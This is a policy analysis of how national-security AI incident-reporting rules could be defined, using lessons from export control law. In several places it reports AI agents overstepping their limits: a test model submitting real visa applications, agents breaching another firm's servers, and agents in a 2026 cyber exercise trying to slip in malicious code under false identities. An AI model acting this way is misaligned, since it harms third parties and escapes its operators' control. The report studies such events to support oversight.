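# Defining reportable AI incidents by their impact on national security

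## What a reporting rule has to define

Incident reporting means notifying an authority when a hazardous technology has failed or nearly failed, so that the authority can respond and others can learn from the failure. Nuclear power, civil aviation, pharmaceuticals and pesticides all have well-established reporting systems, and since 2023 governments have begun to extend the idea to artificial intelligence. A report here is a formal notification to a designated government body. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes reporting from information sharing, which is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society.

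*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. California and New York have since passed their own laws, and the US federal government acted in October 2026. The AI company Anthropic had disclosed that a model under test, told to fill in a practice copy of a visa form, found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete applications there. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI policy, then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). *US requires AI companies to report incidents* (UA.News) reports that the force called this a national security duty and not a voluntary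 step, but mentions no penalty or way of monitoring compliance. The force asked a senior Pentagon official to design the reporting process only some days later, so developers were told to report before anyone had settled what the instruction covered. On 17 October, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the force, was still citing the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (MeriTalk, 2026).

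A workable rule has to define which models it covers, which events count, how serious an event must be, and who must report to whom by when. A covered model is one to which the reporting duty applies. The trigger is the kind of event or finding that must be reported to the authority, and the impact threshold is the severity of actual or likely harm above which the duty begins.

An event must pass all four tests to produce a report. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools, breaks out of a company's internal test and enters another firm's servers. A rule that covers only publicly released models would miss the event, and so would a rule triggered only by model theft. If the impact threshold is death or injury, the break-in falls below it. If only the developer has to report, there will be no report until the developer notices the break-in. Something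 similar happened in 2026, when OpenAI agents breached Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and data. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the think tank GovAI, discusses this gap.

Wei and Heim divide the design of a reporting system more finely, into seven dimensions. Three of them (the type of incident, how far the risk has materialised, and who submits and receives reports) correspond to questions above. The other four are the policy goal, whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory, whether reporters stay anonymous, and what the recipient does after receiving a report. The policy goal matters most for the definitions. Wei and Heim distinguish two goals, learning from past events and holding companies responsible for them. They found that systems rarely do both,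 because a company that expects a fine has little reason to volunteer an embarrassing report.

### Models, developers and dual use

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of task and was not built for one in particular, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its weights are the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. The developer is the organisation that trains or substantially modifies a model. Safeguards are the refusals of dangerous requests, filters, monitoring and access limits that developers place around their models. Most safeguards are separate from the weights, so a thief who copies the weights does not get them.

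The term "dual use" has two conflicting meanings. In US export regulations, it describes items with both commercial and military applications, or with applications in the spread of weapons of mass destruction. In the life sciences and much writing on AI policy, it describes anything that people can use for good or harm. A model that writes convincing letters can be used to defraud pensioners, so it is dual-use in the policy sense even if it has no military application. The export sense covers a model that schedules both army convoys and grocery deliveries, which need not be especially dangerous. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked, used "dual-use foundation model" for models whose abilities pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. That definition depends on how dangerous a model is and has little to do with who its customers are.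 From here on, this report uses "dual use" in the export-law sense of having both civil and military applications.

### Incidents, hazards and near misses

The usual starting point for defining events is the vocabulary of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, wrote it up after a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. An AI incident, in their definition, is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm of one of four kinds:

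- injury to people's health;
- disruption of the running of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights;
- damage to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to any of these harms. A death makes an incident serious, and so does a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A serious hazard is one that could plausibly lead to harm on that scale. The next level above a serious incident is an AI disaster, which disrupts a community or society so badly that it may not be able to cope using its own resources. The definitions also cover deliberate misuse and harm that arises during development, before anyone outside the company has used the system.

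A near miss is an event that could have caused the harm in question but did not, and Perset and Aranda place near misses among the hazards. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, supply an example. As Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes them, agents working on a cybersecurity exercise in July 2026 took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. (The testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the figure is no guide to how often products on sale misbehave.)

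Wei and Heim draw the line differently from the OECD. They count both near misses and events that caused harm as incidents, and use "hazard" for a dangerous condition in the system itself, such as a flaw that nobody has yet triggered. They noted that no consensus definition existed as of July 2025. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) still found definitions inconsistent on whether unrealised harm counts: the EU AI Act mainly covers harm that has occurred, while the laws of California and New York cover some events that only raise the risk. If a statute requires developers to report "incidents" without defining the word, a lawyer could advise with equal confidence that the British open-source episode must be reported or that it need not be.

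### Safety, security and national security

Safety and security incidents also differ in the direction of the harm. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes safety as protecting outsiders from the AI system, and security as protecting the system from malicious outsiders. A chatbot encouraging self-harm is a safety incident, while an intruder tampering with an agent's memory is a security incident. The two call for different reports, because someone investigating a security incident needs to know how the attacker got in, what they touched and which weakness they exploited. In an ordinary security incident, the company operating the system is the injured party, but in a safety incident it may have to report harm that its own product did to someone else.

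NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency drew a related distinction in their guidance of 16 October 2026 on training and evaluating advanced agents. They define a control incident as significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that breaches the limits its operator set. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a computer system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident. An action is uninstructed only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it, so the definition excludes cases where an agent obeys a prompt injection (instructions an attacker has hidden in material the agent reads). The definition does not require harm to outsiders, so the British open-source episode, a near miss by the OECD's measure, seems to qualify as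 a full incident.

National security threats span these categories. Four recur in rules and proposals: weapons that could cause mass casualties, attacks on critical infrastructure, theft of models by hostile states, and loss of control over an AI system. Theft is a security incident, and loss of control is a safety incident because the system itself endangers others. Help with a weapon or an attack on a power grid is harder to classify, because the model may be working as built while its user means harm. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, lists an AI system being used by an attacker as a separate role from being the victim or target. One episode can also move between categories, as when a state steals a model and then uses it to attack a grid. Wei and Heim confined their study to safety and rights incidents and read the incident-response passage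 of President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan as mostly about security incidents. Either scope is reasonable for its purpose, but a national security rule limited to either would miss some of the threats it is meant to cover.

The heading also excludes discrimination by a hiring system, defamation, ordinary fraud and most other harm to consumers. It leaves out nearly all of the OECD's rights category and much of its health and property categories. The boundary varies by country. Perset and Aranda point out that some countries treat the financial and electoral systems as critical infrastructure. A model that disrupted an election could therefore be a national security matter in one country and a matter for the electoral regulator in another. Officials may also stretch the term. The White House invoked national security over visa applications that nobody processed, on a website whose systems the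 State Department said were never compromised.

Two cases show why the choice of heading changes the ranking of events. In the first, a chatbot gives a patient the wrong dose of a medicine and the patient dies. This is a serious incident by the OECD's definitions, but it is a matter for health regulators and the courts, and a defence ministry would learn almost nothing from it. In the second, a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of an advanced model. Nobody is hurt that day, but the theft counts as an incident because the OECD includes violations of industrial property rights under harm to property. That puts it in the same class as the theft of any valuable design. A government's main worry is what the service can now do with a copy that the developer can neither monitor nor recall, which the OECD would class as only a hazard. An impact threshold in deaths or dollars would rank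 the patient's death above the theft. A national security rule needs to rank the theft higher, so its measure of gravity has to include what an event makes possible.

### Whether security needs a regime of its own

Some writers would create a separate reporting regime for these threats. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a legal mandate of this kind. A narrow scope is attractive mainly because it limits the burden on companies and the number of reports. Sidhu and colleagues observe that automated monitors already produce so many alerts that staff must regularly sort and validate them at considerable cost. A vague duty would pass some of that work on to government, because a company that fears punishment for failing to report will report too much.

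The agency's workload would depend heavily on the rule's scope. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* reports that four large developers disclosed roughly 30 cases of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation between July and October 2026. The article, written by a co-founder of a security vendor, puts the true number above 80, based on his own count, which nobody seems to have checked. Even 80 reports in four months would not overwhelm an agency, but a duty to report every harmful answer from a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might.

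Secrecy is a second reason to keep these reports separate from a general register of consumer complaints. Hoefer notes that a candid report describes what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short, so it is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to an engineer. A small regime with few readers could protect such details more easily than a general register.

The argument for defining incidents broadly is that reports can reveal patterns. Perset and Aranda included the words "series of events" in their definitions partly because small incidents can accumulate into a serious one. According to Hoefer, reports on minor failures and near misses can show which control failures recur, which safeguards catch them, and which behaviours look alarming in tests but rarely lead to harm. No widely adopted system collects reports of near misses for AI, though mature high-risk industries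 routinely collect their own. GovAI recommends that mandatory regimes cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and a company's internal use.

Aviation data provide good evidence for accepting reports from many kinds of people, but only indirect evidence about how minor an event a rule should cover. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the US Federal Aviation Administration's reporting systems capture 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Most reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all the reports in the database and added information to another 7% that had also come from other sources.

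Under a narrow scope, the reporter also has to know early on what kind of event has occurred. When an AI agent starts contacting strangers' servers, its developer may not know for days whether the agent acted on its own or an attacker planted the instruction, or whether a foreign state is behind the attacker. If the duty to report begins only once it is clear that the event affects national security, reports will tend to come late.

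The argument from patterns supports extending a rule to less serious events of the same kind, such as a failed attempt to copy weights or an agent that leaves its test environment and does no damage. The case for collecting these seems strong because a larger breach would grow from them. The case for covering other kinds of harm is much weaker. A health regulator would learn a good deal from a thousand wrong doses, but they would provide little evidence about whether a foreign intelligence service can get at a model's weights.

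Voluntary reporting can cover some of the incidents that a mandatory rule leaves out. The Federal Aviation Administration runs at least eight voluntary programmes, for pilots, flight attendants, technicians and others. A government could likewise require reports of a narrow set of AI incidents and invite voluntary reports of a wider set. By Wei and Heim's reasoning, voluntary reporting would work poorly if the agency inviting the reports also imposed the fines.

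## How export control law classifies dual-use goods

Governments have used export controls for decades to decide in advance which civilian products matter to national security. Their main instrument is the control list, which sets out the goods, software and technology that need an export licence, with technical parameters for each. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security maintains the Commerce Control List as part of the Export Administration Regulations. Exporters normally classify their own products, but they can ask the bureau for a ruling.

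### Classifying an item step by step

An exporter first checks whether the item is subject to the regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* applies that phrase to whatever falls under the bureau's jurisdiction. That jurisdiction covers goods, software and technology located in the United States, American items anywhere in the world, and some foreign products made with American parts or know-how. It excludes most software and technology that is already public, and items that only another agency controls, such as most weapons.

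The next step is to find the item's place on the list, which has ten categories, from nuclear materials (0) to aerospace and propulsion (9), according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart*. Each category has the same five product groups: equipment, test and production equipment, materials, software, and technology. "Technology" means the information needed to develop, make, use or repair an item, whether it is in a blueprint or a conversation. The entry for high-performance computers is 4A003, where 4 stands for computers and A for equipment. The last three digits indicate the type of control, with numbers up to 099 used for national security, the 100s for missile technology and the 200s for nuclear non-proliferation.

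The exporter then compares the product with the entry's parameters. Entry 2A226 covers valves with three characteristics: a nominal size of at least 5 mm, a bellows seal, and a body made of or lined with aluminium, nickel or certain alloys of these metals. An engineer can check all three on a data sheet. A valve with a different kind of seal is outside the entry, even if it might be useful in a uranium enrichment plant. Items that match no entry fall into a residual class called EAR99 and can be exported to most destinations without a licence.

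Each entry also lists which of the 14 reasons for control apply to it, and some reasons apply only to part of an entry. The exporter looks these up in the Commerce Country Chart, a grid with countries down the side and reasons for control across the top. An X in the matching cell means the shipment needs a licence unless an exception applies.

The bureau illustrates the procedure with an invented entry, 2A000, and an item worth $10,000 bound for Chad. National security and anti-terrorism controls apply to the whole entry, while nuclear controls apply only to a paragraph that does not describe this item. The chart has an X for Chad under national security but not under anti-terrorism, so the exporter needs a licence or an exception. The exception for low-value shipments has a $5,000 limit, so it does not apply, but another listed exception might. If both cells had been blank, the exporter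 would still have had to check separate prohibitions on particular uses and users.

A company can complete almost all of this process before it has a buyer, because the classification depends on the item and the buyer's country matters only at the last step. This predictability is the main advantage of using export control law as a model for a reporting rule.

### The Wassenaar and European lists

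Much of the American list comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its members agree on common lists, which they have revised every year since 1996, and each member writes the changes into its own law. The group itself has no power to license exports.

The European Union lists dual-use goods in Annex I of Regulation 2021/821. According to the European Commission's *List of dual-use items referred to in Article 3 of this Regulation* (2025), the annex implements the Wassenaar controls, those of three other supplier groups (for nuclear goods, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons), and those of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Annex I uses the same categories and largely the same numbers as the US Commerce Control List, so high-performance computers are 4A003 on both. AEB's *Check your material master*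 (2026), a guide from a trade-software company, notes that any export of an Annex I item from the EU requires a licence. General licences cover many shipments to friendly countries. A US exporter of the same item may not need a licence, depending on the destination's entry in the Commerce Country Chart.

The lists also increasingly differ, because Wassenaar decisions need consensus. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, reports that a Russian veto blocked several additions, and that a growing number of states and the EU then adopted the controls anyway. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* confirms that the annex now includes items on which the supplier groups could not agree unanimously. Some of these have numbers in the 500s, such as 3B501 for chip-making equipment. The American list uses the 500s for firearms,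 spacecraft and related goods, so the same number no longer always refers to the same item in both lists.

EU members may also keep national control lists. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains that once the Commission has published these lists, other members can require licences for the same items. This lets a control spread without a vote of the whole Union, but makes controls somewhat less uniform.

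### A numeric limit and its age

The entry for computers shows how often a technical limit can change when the technology moves quickly. In the 1990s the limit was set in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. Johnson (2000), testifying to the Senate for GAO, the audit office of Congress, described a January 1996 policy that removed controls on most exports of computers up to 2,000 MTOPS, up from 1,500. Stricter limits applied to a third tier of countries that included China, India and Russia. For that tier, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *High Performance Computers* (2002) records an increase to 28,000 MTOPS announced in August 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) put the limit at 85,000, and GAO (2002) reported a further increase to 190,000 in January 2002, almost seven times the limit announced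 17 months earlier.

Johnson counted four presidential revisions of the computer controls between 1993 and February 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration called the January 2001 change the sixth, and another followed a year later, making at least seven in nine years. The revisions greatly reduced the government's workload. According to GAO's *Export Controls*, the number of computer licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. The revisions also shifted customer screening to exporters, who had to keep records of their larger sales, but the information that reached the government was incomplete.

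MTOPS then became a poor measure of computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that MTOPS counted short, low-precision operations, which cheap processors could by then perform in bulk for video and sound. This could overstate a machine's scientific computing power by up to a factor of two. The measure also failed to distinguish racks of ordinary processors from the special-order vector machines (computers that apply one instruction to long rows of numbers at once) that mattered most for military simulation. Meanwhile, other countries were learning to link small unrestricted computers into large ones, and GAO concluded that this made the controls ineffective. Officials considered counting processors, or including memory and interconnection speed, but found that every alternative raised problems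 of definition or required even more confidential data from manufacturers.

The replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts only floating-point operations of 64 bits or more and weights them by type of processor. The formula multiplies the peak rate of vector processors by 0.9 and that of other processors by 0.3, a figure the bureau called a "rough approximation" of their relative performance. The result is in weighted teraflops, or trillions of weighted operations per second. A machine with non-vector processors that peak at 300 teraflops scores 90, which is above the limit of 70 set in 2023, so the entry covers it. At 200 teraflops it would score 60 and fall below the limit. A vector machine would exceed the limit at a peak of only 78 teraflops, which scores 70.2.

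In the Bureau of Industry and Security's official 2008 text, national security and anti-terrorism controls applied to computers above the performance limit, and crime controls also applied if the computers were for computerised fingerprint equipment. A separate entry, for anti-terrorism only, covered computers below the limit, down to a level the bureau had set by reference to the Intel 386, a 1980s processor.

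The first limit under the new formula was 0.75 weighted teraflops. The bureau has raised it at least three times: in 2011, again after the Wassenaar plenary of December 2015, and from 29 to 70 in 2023. Hong Kong's list has a companion entry for computer software that uses the same measure, and the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department marks six amendments to that entry between 2009 and 2025. The American limit rose about 93-fold from 2006 to 2023, equivalent to doubling roughly every two and a half years.

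The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) explains that the limit was last raised, from 29 to 70, because large commercial servers had come close to the old limit and banks, hospitals and genetics laboratories wanted more of them. The Wassenaar states expected the new limit to leave room for "a few years' growth". The US government must also report to Congress 60 days before raising its limit, so the limit cannot rise as fast as computer performance.

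Other entries became outdated in a similar way. The 2023 rule lifted controls, in place since 1996, on four manufacturing processes that had become common in making products such as golf clubs and cars. It also removed controls on a class of silicone fluids that countries outside the group had learned to produce, and raised the power limit for one type of laser from 15 to 25 watts.

The Wassenaar states intended the list to change each year, so it would be unfair to call these revisions a failure. But a limit that rises whenever ordinary products approach it mainly measures how far a machine is ahead of the market. The 2006 figure was based partly on benchmarks from the Defense and Energy departments. By 2023 the stated reasons were commercial, and the rule contains no argument that a machine rated at 50 had become less useful for designing weapons. Lawmakers who use training computation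 to decide which AI models a rule covers must also choose whether their threshold should track danger or the market.

### Devices for what the parameters miss

Some items meet no numerical limit but exist only to serve a controlled product. Many entries therefore cover anything "specially designed" for a listed purpose, and the Bureau of Industry and Security uses a two-stage test to decide what qualifies. The first stage covers an item if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the performance or function in the entry. It also covers parts, accessories and software for use in or with a listed product. The second stage releases some of these items, such as screws, springs, and a gasket that fits both a listed tractor and an ordinary pick-up truck already in production. It also releases a part or program developed for general purposes rather than for a particular product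 or type of product, provided the maker can prove this with documents from the time of development, such as design notes, marketing plans or contracts. According to the bureau's *Specially Designed FAQs*, only the first stage applies to finished products and materials.

The bureau gives the example of a garage door opener. Entry 1A007 covers equipment specially designed to set off explosive charges electrically. An opener sends a coded signal that makes another device act, so a bomb-maker could use one as a trigger. The entry does not cover the opener, because its range is short and its coding is too simple for setting off explosives. The entry would cover a transmitter with long range, advanced coding and signals specific to blasting caps. Classification depends on what the designers built into the product, regardless of foreseeable misuse by a customer.

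Catch-all controls require licences for unlisted items based on who will use them or for what purpose. (The bureau also uses "catch-all" for list entries that cover unnamed parts.) Under part 744 of the American regulations, an exporter may need a licence even for an ordinary pump if it knows that the pump is going to a nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons programme. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that this is so, which means a company cannot protect itself by not asking. The government also publishes an Entity List of foreign organisations to which exporters may not send specified items without a licence.

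Some of the newer end-use controls also set numerical thresholds. One restricts items for supercomputers in China, which the regulations define as systems with at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit computing capacity, or 200 at lower precision, within 41,600 cubic feet. Even an exporter of cables must therefore know the computing capacity and volume of the system they will be used in.

Article 4 of the EU regulation contains a similar catch-all, which includes a reporting duty. If an exporter is aware that an unlisted dual-use item is intended for a weapons programme or another of the named uses, it must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require a licence. The company's knowledge triggers this duty, without any technical parameter. The duty's weakness is that it depends on what the company notices and admits.

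When officials know something that an exporter does not, the Commerce Department can send the company an is-informed letter, a notice that a specific export needs a licence. The letter takes effect without public comment, and competitors may never see it. In August 2022 the chip designer Nvidia received one covering sales of its A100 and H100 processors to China, about six weeks before the department published a general rule on advanced chips. Anthropic received such letters in 2026. The letters are useful in an emergency because they take effect quickly, but they give other companies no definition they can apply to themselves.

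The bureau can also create a temporary entry for a product that is not yet on the list. These entries are numbered 0Y521, where Y is replaced by the letter for the product group, so software is 0D521. Exporters generally need a licence to send such an item anywhere except Canada while officials decide on its permanent classification. The entry lapses after a year unless the bureau extends it or moves the item to a permanent entry. In January 2020 the bureau used 0D521 for software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images. The entry covered only programs with every feature in its description, including a graphical interface for selecting examples of the object sought. Temporary entries let the bureau control a product sooner, but officials still have to identify the product and describe it exactly.

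### The intrusion-software entry

In December 2013 the Wassenaar states added controls on the tools behind commercial spyware. European companies had sold such tools to governments that used them against dissidents, and Britain proposed an entry to stop the trade. No numerical limit suited the entry, so the drafters defined the software by what it does. "Intrusion software" is software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools or to defeat a device's protections. It must also extract or alter data, or change a program's normal path so that the program runs instructions from outside.

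The states controlled the systems and programs for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the intrusion software itself, so a traveller with an infected phone breaks no rule. The European Union added these controls to Annex I at the end of 2014.

The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed an American version in May 2015 that would have required a licence for exports to every destination except Canada. The bureau also planned to generally refuse licences for products that included or supported a rootkit (software that hides an intruder's presence) or a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw unknown to the manufacturer).

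The proposal drew more than 250 comments, many from security researchers and companies who said it would cover defensive work. To get a flaw repaired, a researcher often has to convince the manufacturer that it is real by sending code that exploits it and explaining how the code gets past the device's protections. That explanation counts as technology for developing intrusion software. Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their own systems, rely on programs that generate and deliver intrusion software. American rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so a conversation between two colleagues in one office might have needed a licence. Google warned that it might have to apply for thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences.

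The bureau had said that information about a vulnerability and its causes would not be controlled. Google replied that it sometimes would be, since engineers discuss a flaw alongside ways to exploit it. The general exemption for published information did not help much either, because responsible researchers keep a flaw private until the manufacturer has fixed it.

The bureau never finalized the proposal, and the United States went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate. In December 2017 the member states exempted two activities from the technology controls. The first is vulnerability disclosure, which means identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. The second is cyber incident response, which means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. The states also exempted software that only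 installs updates with the permission of a system's owner or administrator, provided that the updated product is not itself intrusion software or a tool for it.

The American rule appeared in October 2021 and took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original entry. It includes a licence exception that allows exports of most cybersecurity products to most destinations. The exception does not cover countries under the strictest controls or many government customers in countries of concern. It also does not apply if the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the product on a system without the owner's permission.

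The 2013 definition described intrusion software fairly accurately, but attackers and defenders use software that works the same way, so no refinement of the technical description could separate them. The later rules distinguish them by purpose, recipient and permission. A reporting trigger worded as "the model produced a working exploit" would also fail to separate attackers from defenders, since penetration testers routinely ask for exploits.

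### What the devices presuppose

A list entry depends on an identifiable item that stays the same between classification and delivery. A valve measured at the factory, for example, is the same valve when it arrives in Chad. If its maker changes the design, the regulations treat the result as a new item that must be classified again. The "specially designed" test also requires a design history, because the answer depends on what the developers intended and can document. Officials need less foresight to create a temporary 0Y521 entry, but they must still be able to describe the object well enough for other exporters to recognise it.

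Numerical limits also require a parameter that stays connected to the danger for long enough to be worth writing into law. The dimensions and lining of a valve meet this condition, but computer performance met it for only a few years at a time, and only because officials kept revising the limit and once replaced the unit.

Catch-all controls and is-informed letters can apply without a technical parameter, but they require a discrete shipment, transmission or release from an exporter to a recipient who can be checked. Licensing works because the exporter must stop before the transfer and get permission, which a spy who copies a design never does. An AI agent that exceeds its limits inside its developer's own network may transfer nothing to anyone, in which case the American procedure would not begin.

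## The first uses of export controls on AI models

The US Commerce Department has twice tried to apply export controls to AI models themselves, rather than to the chips that run them. In January 2025 its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the weights of the most advanced models to the control list, using a published numerical threshold, but officials never enforced the entry. In June 2026 the department sent Anthropic a private letter about two named models. The letter was not based on a published threshold, and Anthropic then switched both models off worldwide.

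### The entry for model weights

BIS announced the 2025 rule a week before President Biden left office. Much of it dealt with advanced chips, and BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* describes the other part as a new control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private, usually letting customers use the model over the internet.

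The new entry, 4E091, was in the computer category and the technology product group. Its threshold was 10²⁶ computational operations, a count of the arithmetic done in training. A common estimate of this count is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. By that estimate, a model with one trillion weights falls below the threshold if trained on 15 trillion tokens (9 × 10²⁵ operations) and exceeds it if trained on 17 trillion (1.02 × 10²⁶ operations).

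A developer could therefore classify a model from its training records, much as a manufacturer classifies a valve from a data sheet. But the calculation doesn't measure what the model can do, so a mediocre model trained inefficiently could need a licence while a more dangerous one trained with half the computation did not.

Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) likewise describes the control as applying to certain advanced closed-weight models. Openly published weights stayed outside it, consistent with the general exemption for published software and technology. This makes sense for a licensing system, since nobody can license a file that anyone may download. But a developer could also escape the control by publishing the weights, the one form of release that no one can reverse. An incident rule that copied the exemption would exclude open models even when someone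 used one in an attack.

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also covered some model weights produced abroad. Jurisdiction over these depended partly on the "complete plant", or major component of a plant, that produced them. This test comes from a provision written for factories, and for model weights the plant is presumably a data centre.

The entry was short-lived. The rule technically took effect on the day it was announced, but companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2025). Two days before that deadline, BIS announced that it was rescinding the rule, saying the new requirements would have stifled American innovation (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS told its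 officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement.

However, the law firm Baker McKenzie pointed out soon afterwards that the press release had not changed the text of the regulations, because BIS had published no formal notice. Lawyers writing in 2026 still differed on the rule's status, with some describing it as rescinded and others as unenforced. Either way, the government had no working control on model weights when it decided to act against Anthropic.

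### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable had the stricter safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos was for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

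Bloomberg obtained a copy, which its report in Business Standard quotes. Until further notice, Anthropic needed an individual licence before any export, re-export or transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the regulations define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, and any entity incorporated elsewhere. The requirement therefore applied to foreign customers inside the country and to some of Anthropic's own staff.

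On the same day, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company would disable both models for every customer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company went further than the letter required because the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An article in National Law Review shows how hard such a check would be. Many customers build Anthropic's models into their own sales tools, coding software and automated agents, so a request often comes from a program. To comply user by user, Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of its customers' employees, and perhaps of the people those customers serve.

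Lutnick eased the restrictions in a second letter on 26 June, which cited "significant progress" in talks and allowed the release of Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). The law firm Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, says the exemption also covered those partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that more than a hundred companies and some government agencies regained access. Fable 5 remained under the original restriction. Mythos 5 came back first despite having fewer safeguards, presumably because officials could vet its recipients, whose identity by then evidently mattered more to the department than the model's ability.

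The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Lutnick confirmed the decision. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the decision followed security commitments by the company. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the department reserved the right to reconsider.

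### Whether a model is technology

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) lets BIS tell a company that specific exports need a licence because of an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in certain countries, including China and Russia. Both grounds require a controllable item and an export of that item.

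In export law, "technology" means information needed to develop, make or use another item, but Mayer Brown notes that the letter does not identify the items for which Fable and Mythos are necessary. The regulations' definition includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier and does not refer to AI models.

The answer may depend on which part of the system the department meant to control. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the weights, the model's outputs and access to the running model. He finds that weights fit export law best, since whoever has them can run the model. But Anthropic keeps the weights on its servers, so customers never receive them. A control on weights alone would mainly have affected foreign employees, including some who would have to repair the safeguards.

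Rozenshtein argues that a model's outputs could also qualify as technology if they contain information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as a tool for cyberattacks. The control list already covers technology for developing intrusion software, so this theory could rely on an existing entry. Harvard Law Review replies that Lutnick's letter named the models but did not mention particular outputs or the controlled items they might help to build. General access to a model is hard to treat as the transfer of a specific piece of information, because an answer does not exist until someone requests it.

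The theory about outputs would suit a much narrower order. BIS could require a licence before a foreign customer received, say, working instructions for a controlled intrusion tool. Such an order would depend on Anthropic's filters detecting those instructions, and the dispute between the company and the government was about how reliable those filters were.

### Whether remote access is an export

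For most customers, the more important legal question was whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. BIS had long treated remote use of software as a service rather than an export. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which say that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website when it sent the letter.

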